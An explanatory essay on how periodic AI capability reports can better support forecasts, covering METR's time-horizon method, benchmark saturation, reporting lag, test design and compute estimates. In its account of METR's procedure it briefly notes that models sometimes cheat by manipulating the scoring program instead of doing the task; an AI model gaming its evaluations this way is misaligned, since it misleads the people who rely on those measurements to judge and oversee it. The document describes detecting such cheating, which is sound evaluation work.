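# How to design periodic AI capability reports that help forecast fast progress

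## What capability reports are and what forecasters need from them

An AI capability report is a recurring publication on what AI systems can do at a given date and how that has changed. Governments consult these reports when deciding what to regulate. Forecasters use them to judge how fast AI is improving and when it might reach a level they care about, such as the ability to do a week of a programmer's work unaided.

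Some capability reports come from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, summarised two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The United States has a smaller counterpart inside the Commerce Department, but it now publishes less. By June 2026 the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology still published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of one Chinese model. By November the US body had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center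 for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Scientific panels and universities also publish capability reports. More than 100 independent experts guided the second International AI Safety Report, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, and Stanford University publishes a yearly AI Index. Among non-profits, METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Epoch AI collects benchmark results and data on computing. Developers have recently started publishing too. Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it uses its computing power. Developers can measure models that outsiders cannot access, but they also have a commercial interest in how the figures look.

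A leaderboard ranks named systems by score for readers who want to know which one is best today. Such rankings influence what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise, as Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?*. AISI's report instead gives aggregated results and trends, and avoids comparing particular models or developers. Forecasters need the leaderboard's named systems and quick updates, as well as the AISI report's record of how results changed over several years.

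### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The frontier is the best performance any system has reached by a given date, so on a chart it rises in steps and never falls. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index* that models of quite different ability get similar scores both near 0% and near 100%.

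The time horizon expresses a model's ability in units of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

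A capability index combines many benchmark results into a single scale. Epoch AI's is the best-known public example. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measures what went into the model, whereas the other measures here concern what it can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reports that training compute for frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

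### From a dated series to a forecast

Suppose that a report gives the 50% time horizon of the best available model every six months. The figures below are invented.

| Date of measurement | Time horizon | Doublings since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 1 July 2025 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 1 January 2026 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 1 July 2026 | 12 hours | 3.58 |

A forecaster working in early 2026 has the first three rows. The horizon has doubled every six months, so a plot of the doublings is a straight line. If the threshold is 32 hours, or four working days, the frontier has to double three more times from 4 hours. At that rate this takes eighteen months, so the forecast date is 1 July 2027. The same line gives 8 hours for July 2026.

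Then the July figure comes in at 12. The forecaster can fit a new line through all four points by least squares, which shortens the doubling time to about 5.1 months and brings the threshold date forward to early March 2027. A bolder forecaster might treat the last six months as the new pace, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 months and a date in mid-December 2026. A sceptic might attribute the jump to one unusual model or a quirk of the tests, and keep July 2027. A single new point can't settle which forecast is right, but it has moved the plausible dates by up to seven months.

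Real forecasts follow the same steps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line to the scores of models that set a new record on its combined scale, and finds growth of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line gives a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive and says the trend may already have changed, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering.

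Extrapolation assumes continuity, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. This is its main weakness. It also requires every point in the series to measure the same thing, which a long record of scores may not do. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) documents this problem. Over a single year, however, extrapolation works rather well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's forecasts of AI progress by the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest error among the five benchmarks was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model reached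 82%. Some of the forecasters who explained their Cybench figures had not extrapolated the existing trend.

### How a report falls behind

Reporting lag is the time between the state of affairs a report describes and the moment someone reads it. A report can trail the frontier because its tests are too easy to measure the strongest systems, because it comes out late, or because it leaves those systems out. In spring 2026, METR's time-horizon page had all three problems.

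METR's tests began to reach their ceiling as models passed most of the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), which a METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a measured horizon of 12 hours. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, because the suite held so few tasks that the model could not do. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A ceiling is worse for a forecaster than a missing measurement, because it can look like a slowdown. If the true horizon in the invented series went from 12 to 24 to 48 hours and the tests could register no more than 16, the chart would go flat while the true horizon kept doubling.

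METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Testing alone delays a capability report. METR's runs on a new model should in theory take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. Writing and clearing an official report takes longer. AISI's report covered models released up to October 2025 and was published on 18 December. By Sarma and colleagues' count, four developers released major new models in between, from 17 November to 11 December.

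Delays matter more when progress is faster. If ability doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *L* months old understates the present frontier by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. A year-old figure is therefore too low by a factor of 3.3 if the doubling time is seven months, which Sarma and colleagues give for METR's time horizons from 2019 to 2025, and by a factor of eight if it is four months, which Newsroom America gives for METR's older chart.

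A forecaster who knows the date of each measurement can correct for the delay by extending the trend, but this can't account for a change of pace since the measurement. AISI's December report put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks at roughly eight months. By May 2026, AISI was describing a doubling "every few months", with recent models ahead of its earlier trends. A forecast that extended the December figure at the December rate would have been too low.

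Even a prompt report with hard tests will mislead if it leaves out the strongest systems. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon, and METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff and prioritizes evaluations that bear on risk. Unreleased models pose a harder problem. Sarma and colleagues observe that a new capability probably exists first inside the company that built it, but METR publishes its estimate only once a model is public. A report should therefore state whether its series follows the public frontier or the internal one.

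### A standard of usefulness

A capability report is useful for forecasting if a forecaster who has it predicts the next period better than one who has only the earlier data. This is a more direct test than how thorough the report is or how authoritative its authors are.

We can apply this to the invented series. Someone without the July 2026 report extends the first three points and predicts 16 hours for January 2027. Someone with it uses the line through all four points and predicts 24. If the January figure is 22 hours, the first forecast is off by 0.46 doublings and the second by 0.13, so the report's value is the difference, about a third of a doubling. If the figure were 15 hours, the July jump would have made the forecast worse, and the report's value would be negative. Because one comparison proves little, the measure is the average gain over many periods, using the same forecasting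 method with and without the report.

If a report uses a saturated benchmark, it is easy to predict that the best score in the next issue will again be close to 100%, but that prediction says little about progress. The forecast target therefore has to be a measure on which the best models can still score higher, even if that means using a later and harder test than the one in the report.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) provides some evidence that dated results help forecasters. It gives several forecasting methods only the evaluations from earlier periods and scores their predictions for the next one. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using just the latest result cut the average error by 45.1% compared with using the mean of all past results. In the monthly data, methods that modelled the trajectory did better still. The experiment compares forecasting methods,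 not reports, but it implies that a publisher who combines a year of results into one undated average discards much of the information a forecaster could have used.

Outdated baselines also make forecasts less accurate, though perhaps by less than one would expect. The 2025 survey gave participants a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based partly on a figure from August 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that an up-to-date baseline would have been about $6.4 billion, which would have given $19.2 billion at the threefold growth that the more bullish respondents assumed. By that estimate, the outdated baseline explains less than a quarter of the miss. Most of the rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a year, which respondents did not expect.

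Participants in the same survey forecast benchmark scores well but had mixed results on real-world effects. They underestimated revenue and how much models could help people trying to make biological weapons. The standard is therefore limited, because a report can improve forecasts of the next benchmark score and still leave readers unsure what that score will mean outside the test.

### Where other purposes pull apart

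Most publishers of capability reports have aims beyond forecasting. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the report is meant to support transparency, public understanding, better policy and closer work with developers, and cautions that it "should not be read as a forecast". The International AI Safety Report brings evidence together for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in *First key update*. It would be unfair to judge either report only by how well it helps forecasters, since its publishers didn't set out to do that. But these aims sometimes conflict with helping forecasters, and a publisher who wants to help them has to decide which aims come first.

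A few plain statements serve the general public best, but forecasters want dates, error ranges and the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget each model had. METR's time-horizon chart gave much of this detail and became widely known, but according to Newsroom America, people often misread it because its measures were complex.

Safety decisions require another kind of evidence. A developer that wants to show a model is not dangerous needs an upper bound on its abilities, and a test that every model fails completely is ideal for that. Such a test is nearly useless to a forecaster, because scores that are all zero show no trend. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher risk level, the company relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers. All 16 said that the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague,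 but a single survey with a unanimous answer gives forecasters very little indication of when that answer will change.

A measure that works well for prediction may work badly as a legal or voluntary limit. The current example is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Part of the problem would apply to any measure, because once a number determines what a company may do, the company has a reason to influence it,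 which is likely to make the number less useful for forecasting.

Secrecy is the most direct of these conflicts. Officials may withhold a detailed account of what models can do if they fear it would help an adversary, and Hsiao connects the reported American halt with national security concerns. An unpublished assessment can still guide the government that commissioned it, but forecasters outside government have only the earlier data.

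## Choosing tests that still discriminate among the strongest models

A percentage score is most informative to a forecaster near the middle of its range. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve where each fixed step in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. The table below shows successive models' scores on a 200-question benchmark, where each model has four times the odds of the one before. The last column is the gain in score divided by its standard error, the size of change that chance alone would typically produce. A gain of less than about two standard errors is hard to distinguish from noise.

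| Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| 94.1% | 98.5% | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 98.5% | 99.6% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Every row represents the same improvement in ability. The change in score is obvious between 20% and 80%, but near 100% it is too small to distinguish from noise, and the same is true near zero. Real benchmarks also contain questions with wrong answer keys and tasks that don't run properly, so a reader who sees a score of 96% can't tell whether the model could still improve or has already solved every valid item.

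Even in the middle of the range, equal gains in score need not be equal gains in ability. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may be good only for ranking models, not for showing how much better one is than another. A forecaster needs to know the size of the difference to estimate how fast AI is progressing.

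Models can also move through a test's useful range very quickly. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes on METR's software tasks and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points gives o3 roughly a one-in-ten chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours. Less than eleven months after METR published o3's result, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the suite as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

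### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon addresses the problem of units by measuring tasks in hours of human work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Its strengths and weaknesses both come from how METR builds it.

METR starts with a set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version used until autumn 2026, which had 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task, because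 a thousand people could each solve one.

The next step is to time people working as quickly as they can, typically in about four attempts per task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

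METR first uses a small development set of tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures unrelated to ability. The model then attempts each task in a separate test set six times independently, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Programs and people search these runs for cheating, such as manipulating the scoring program instead of doing the task, and reviewers rescore the runs that involved cheating.

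The last step is the curve. For each model METR fits

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *a* reflects the model's ability and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the *t* at which log₂(*t*) equals *a*/*b*. The 80% horizon is the point where the odds of success are four to one, and it is always shorter. For GPT-5 the two figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points imply that each doubling of task length divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, it would succeed about 36% of the time.

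The distance between the two horizons matters to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The arithmetic supports METR, since measuring a success rate of 98% to within one percentage point either way takes nearly 800 independent attempts. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but a manager deciding what to delegate needs to know how long those horizons are, which the trend alone doesn't show.

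### How far to trust the hours

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They refitted METR's results for 26 models with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in the suite was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises and look the same on METR's chart. The new curve predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range that frontier models passed some time ago.

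Their warning about longer tasks matters more for current models. The straight-line relationship between difficulty and human time may not hold for tasks of 50 or 200 hours. If difficulty levels off there, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the time horizon. They propose estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and plotting it against human time, which would show any flat stretch.

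They also found that repeated runs of a model on the same task are not independent. If they were, we would expect about 60% of the sets of runs to be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs at one task therefore give far less information than single runs at six tasks, so a publisher with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more tasks.

The human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those timings through to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR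 gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

This is fairly reassuring for forecasts that depend on the slope, but less so for forecasts of when the horizon will reach a given number of hours. Predicting that the horizon will double three times in a year requires only the slope, while predicting the month in which AI can do a week of work also requires the level. A factor of 2.3 in the level is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the predicted date by nearly five months if the doubling time is four months.

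### The ceiling of spring 2026

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). For models released from 2019 up to that month, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The horizons doubled about every seven months, a rate that later forecasts adopted. The horizons of later models quickly approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

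| Model | METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, uses the figure for Opus 4.5 as its example. METR had moved to a larger suite by the time of the last two rows, so the table mixes two versions of the test. Joining such versions properly requires a statistical link between them.

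METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it must build much longer ones. In January, Cotra had published a forecast for the end of 2026 with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, but also did not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks were more often guesses.

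At the start of April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Five weeks later, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours, and posted its notice about the 16-hour limit. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, so at four months per doubling, it leaves Mythos Preview's place on the trend uncertain by nearly eleven months. The longest tasks in the suite took people up to 30 hours, which suggests, as a rule of thumb, that measurement with similar suites becomes unreliable at about half the length of their longest tasks.

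After Mythos Preview METR added no further points to that chart. Its next one used a new suite.

### The November 2026 update

The update by Kinniment and colleagues appeared on 20 November 2026 and covers public models. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and growth has continued on the longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the frontier had reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast more than a month before the end of the year. The older chart showed a doubling time of about four months. That small difference is weak evidence of acceleration, because it depends on how one fits the curves and the two estimates come from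 different task suites.

Results on the open-ended tasks were different. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's own work, and its researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But newer models are getting better at designing evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 received a grade that METR describes as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

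The scale used to grade evaluation designs had several levels, so it registered change between the two years even though no design was useful in either. A count of useful designs would have been zero both times, leaving forecasters nothing to extrapolate. However, graders have to apply such a scale consistently from year to year, and nobody knows whether the steps between grades are equal. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

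The split between the two kinds of task may come from how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever leads to success. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but poorly when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Benchmarks that need automatic scoring therefore tend to contain the tasks on which training has worked best. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

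### Benchmark horizons and work inside the companies

METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Its professionals start each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon means eight hours of a newcomer's work, and someone who knew the project might need much less. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole product than when a program scored it. These findings don't measure the size of the gap between the benchmark and paid work, but two developers have now published data that outsiders can use to estimate it.

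OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. In it, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

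The September and November statements are compatible, because a system can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon, particularly if the long tasks are well defined. But the two statements would leave a forecaster with quite different impressions, and only the November one includes a success rate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam uses these data to compare the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with what the popular forecasts imply. Google's figures come from the document it published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. METR's chart had stopped at its ceiling, so Naam estimated benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The comparison also includes *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

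| Benchmark or scenario, at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI-based estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI-based estimate for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The internal horizons can be calculated from the last row. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts required, and concludes that the charts are misleading about both the rate of progress and its current level.

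Naam records critics' replies that the ECI may not be the best index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two developers, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Each reply is stronger against some rows of the table than others.

The largest ratios depend a good deal on the choice of index. Naam's frontier figure of 26.7 hours is extrapolated from one scale to another, and it looks high given METR's own result. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its success falls off with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. That is about a quarter of Naam's figure but close to the 6.6 hours that a 33-fold gap implies for OpenAI. So the 33-fold ratio holds fairly well when the index changes, but the larger ratio probably doesn't.

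A lead for Anthropic would have a similar effect. It could explain why the frontier on 1 September was well above the models that OpenAI and Google were using, and so why 133 is larger than 33. It can't explain the 33, because that figure compares the benchmark and the workplace for the same models. Anthropic's own figures might show how far ahead it is, but Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, and that METR had to redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment of the company.

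The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious of the three, because a few such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. METR removes or repairs them before it publishes, but in a workplace an employee may ask for something that needs a password the agent lacks or a file that no longer exists. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, GPT-5 would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Based on its curve, its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to 88. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon at all, however capable it was.

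OpenAI's figures roughly fit this pattern. OpenAI measured 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, so its internal 50% horizon must be somewhere above two hours. METR's estimate of 40 hours is perhaps fifteen times that, so the gap is about half as large at 50% success as at 80%. Impossible tasks would narrow the gap this way, but so would ordinary unreliability on messy work, and only a review of the failed tasks could distinguish these explanations.

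Some of the remaining gap may come from a difference in whose time is measured. If the internal durations are for researchers who know their own code, a task that takes them 12 minutes could take one of METR's newcomers an hour. This and the impossible tasks together probably don't explain a factor of 33, and Naam is still right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how much of a company's work an agent can do unsupervised.

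How a forecaster should treat the gap depends on whether it is stable. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings. At 3.6 months a doubling, the time horizon on workplace tasks would reach any given length about a year and a half after the benchmark horizon did, and the benchmark would still be an excellent leading indicator. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, the delay grows and forecasters can't apply the benchmark's doubling time to real work. Four months of data from one company are too few to show whether the gap is widening. The mix of tasks may also have changed. OpenAI's September report describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work, and people who delegate harder tasks as the models improve will hold the success rate down. To distinguish a widening gap from a change in the tasks, a company would have to give each new model the same sample of real tasks.

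### Rules for selecting tests

Headroom matters most when choosing a test. The best model should fail a large part of the test when it first enters a report, and a score between about 20% and 50% leaves room for several steps of clear improvement. Experience in spring 2026 suggests that a suite measuring time horizons needs tasks at least twice as long as the highest horizon the publisher hopes to measure. If the best model's horizon is 40 hours and the publisher wants room for two more doublings, the suite has to measure horizons up to 160 hours, so it needs some tasks of around 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work.

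Human baselines help readers interpret a score outside the test. The publisher should state how many people attempted each task, how many failed, and which times are only estimates, since ErnestScribbler's reanalysis shows how much a time horizon in hours depends on these details. It should also state how experienced the people were, so that others can check whether the hardest tasks went to the strongest people. Human completion time is a poor measure of difficulty in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it correlated poorly with AI success at understanding videos, and a later study that found the same across a broad range of economic tasks. A publisher entering a new field should test the correlation on a pilot set of tasks before promising to report a horizon in hours.

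A report should include some tasks that are hard to verify, despite the trouble they cause. If it includes only checkable tasks, it measures the kind of work on which AI improves fastest, and readers will assume the results apply to all work. Skilled people have to grade the open-ended tasks, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model did the work. The report should present their grades as a separate series, because averaging them into the time horizon would hide the difference between the two kinds of task, which was the most informative result of METR's November update.

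At least part of the suite has to stay secret, because a model that has seen the tasks in training can score well without being able to do similar work. Marcus, otherwise a severe critic of the chart, acknowledges in *The latest AI scaling graph* that most of the problems in METR's original collection were unpublished for this reason. Keeping tasks secret takes continuing effort, and for its private tasks METR uses only providers that agree to keep no data from the runs. The results can still be public. METR publishes its analysis code and its raw data on runs, and the reanalyses above depended on both.

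Long tasks are expensive to include in a test suite. Suppose a suite needs 30 tasks of 80 hours each, with four human attempts at every task. Those attempts would take 9,600 hours of skilled work, or nearly five working years, and cost $960,000 at $100 an hour. Designing the tasks, checking them and running the models would cost extra. Running the models is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of coding agents in a day. If the number of tasks and attempts stays the same, the cost of timing people rises in proportion to the length of the tasks. If the length of tasks at the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, timing people on a suite that keeps pace will cost about ten times as much after a year.

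No publisher can pay that for long. A publisher can instead time people on a few of the longest tasks and use expert estimates for the others, or time separate stages of a long task and add them up. Both methods save money but make the hours less certain. The second also assumes that a long task is no harder than its stages done separately, which is doubtful when an early mistake ruins all the later work. A publisher using either method should mark the affected tasks and give a wider interval.

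Finally, each test needs a date by which its successor must be ready. If the suite is reliable up to *C* hours, the best model is at *H* hours and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the months remaining are

*d* · log₂(*C* / *H*)

If a test suite has a ceiling of 160 hours and the frontier is at 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, the frontier would reach the ceiling after two doublings, or 7.2 months. A publisher that needs six months to build the next suite and two months to run the old and new ones side by side is already late. The publisher should include the projected date in the report and recalculate it for each issue.

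The formula needs a margin for surprises. In December 2025, METR published a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. With a ceiling of 16 hours and a doubling time of four months, the formula would have put the date when models reached the suite's ceiling in mid-July. Mythos Preview reached it on 8 May. The replacement suite came out on 20 November, more than six months later, which was long enough for the frontier time horizon to double almost twice at the pace METR now reports.

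## Tracking compute, pretraining loss and AI's share of AI research

When a test suite reaches its ceiling, as METR's did in May 2026, forecasters can still follow what goes into AI development. Without any new test tasks, a report can track developers' computing power, their models' pretraining loss (how well the models predict text after the first stage of training), and the share of research done by AI. To help forecasters, a measure should change before capability does, and outsiders should be able to observe or at least check it. Compute is the easiest for outsiders to observe, but its link to capability has weakened. Pretraining loss and AI's share of research are closer to the development work itself, but so far readers have to rely on the companies for both.

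### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI estimates compute for chips, data centres and training runs. For chips, it estimates manufacturers' sales from company accounts and shipment figures, then converts different chips into a common unit. It also tracks where the chips go. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

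Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to track data centres. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and because nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, the amount of cooling can be used to estimate roughly how much power the site uses. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. A 300-megawatt site whose chips each need 1.5 kilowatts, cooling included, would hold about 200,000.

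Training runs are harder to estimate, because a satellite image can't show what a company does with its chips. If the developer has disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text, the usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. For each token, a parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Without those disclosures, the estimate has to come from the hardware:

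operations ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

If 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 90 days at 40% of that peak, they perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. For a closed model, an outsider has to guess most of these factors, and the errors multiply. If the company used half the chips for half the time, the true figure is a quarter of the estimate. Many closed models have no public estimate.

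The computing capacity that companies add each quarter (not the total installed) has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold a year. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. A single supplier can noticeably affect the figure. For example, Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much compute in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second.

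Developers have to install chips before they can train on them, so changes in capacity come before changes in capability, and construction is an even earlier indicator. But the growth of new capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year while capability growth sped up. Bogaart and colleagues note that Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models. A forecaster who took the chip slowdown as a sign of slower AI progress would have got the direction wrong.

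### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders an unusual chance to check their estimates of training compute. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that these estimates had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added on X that many were far below that figure, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

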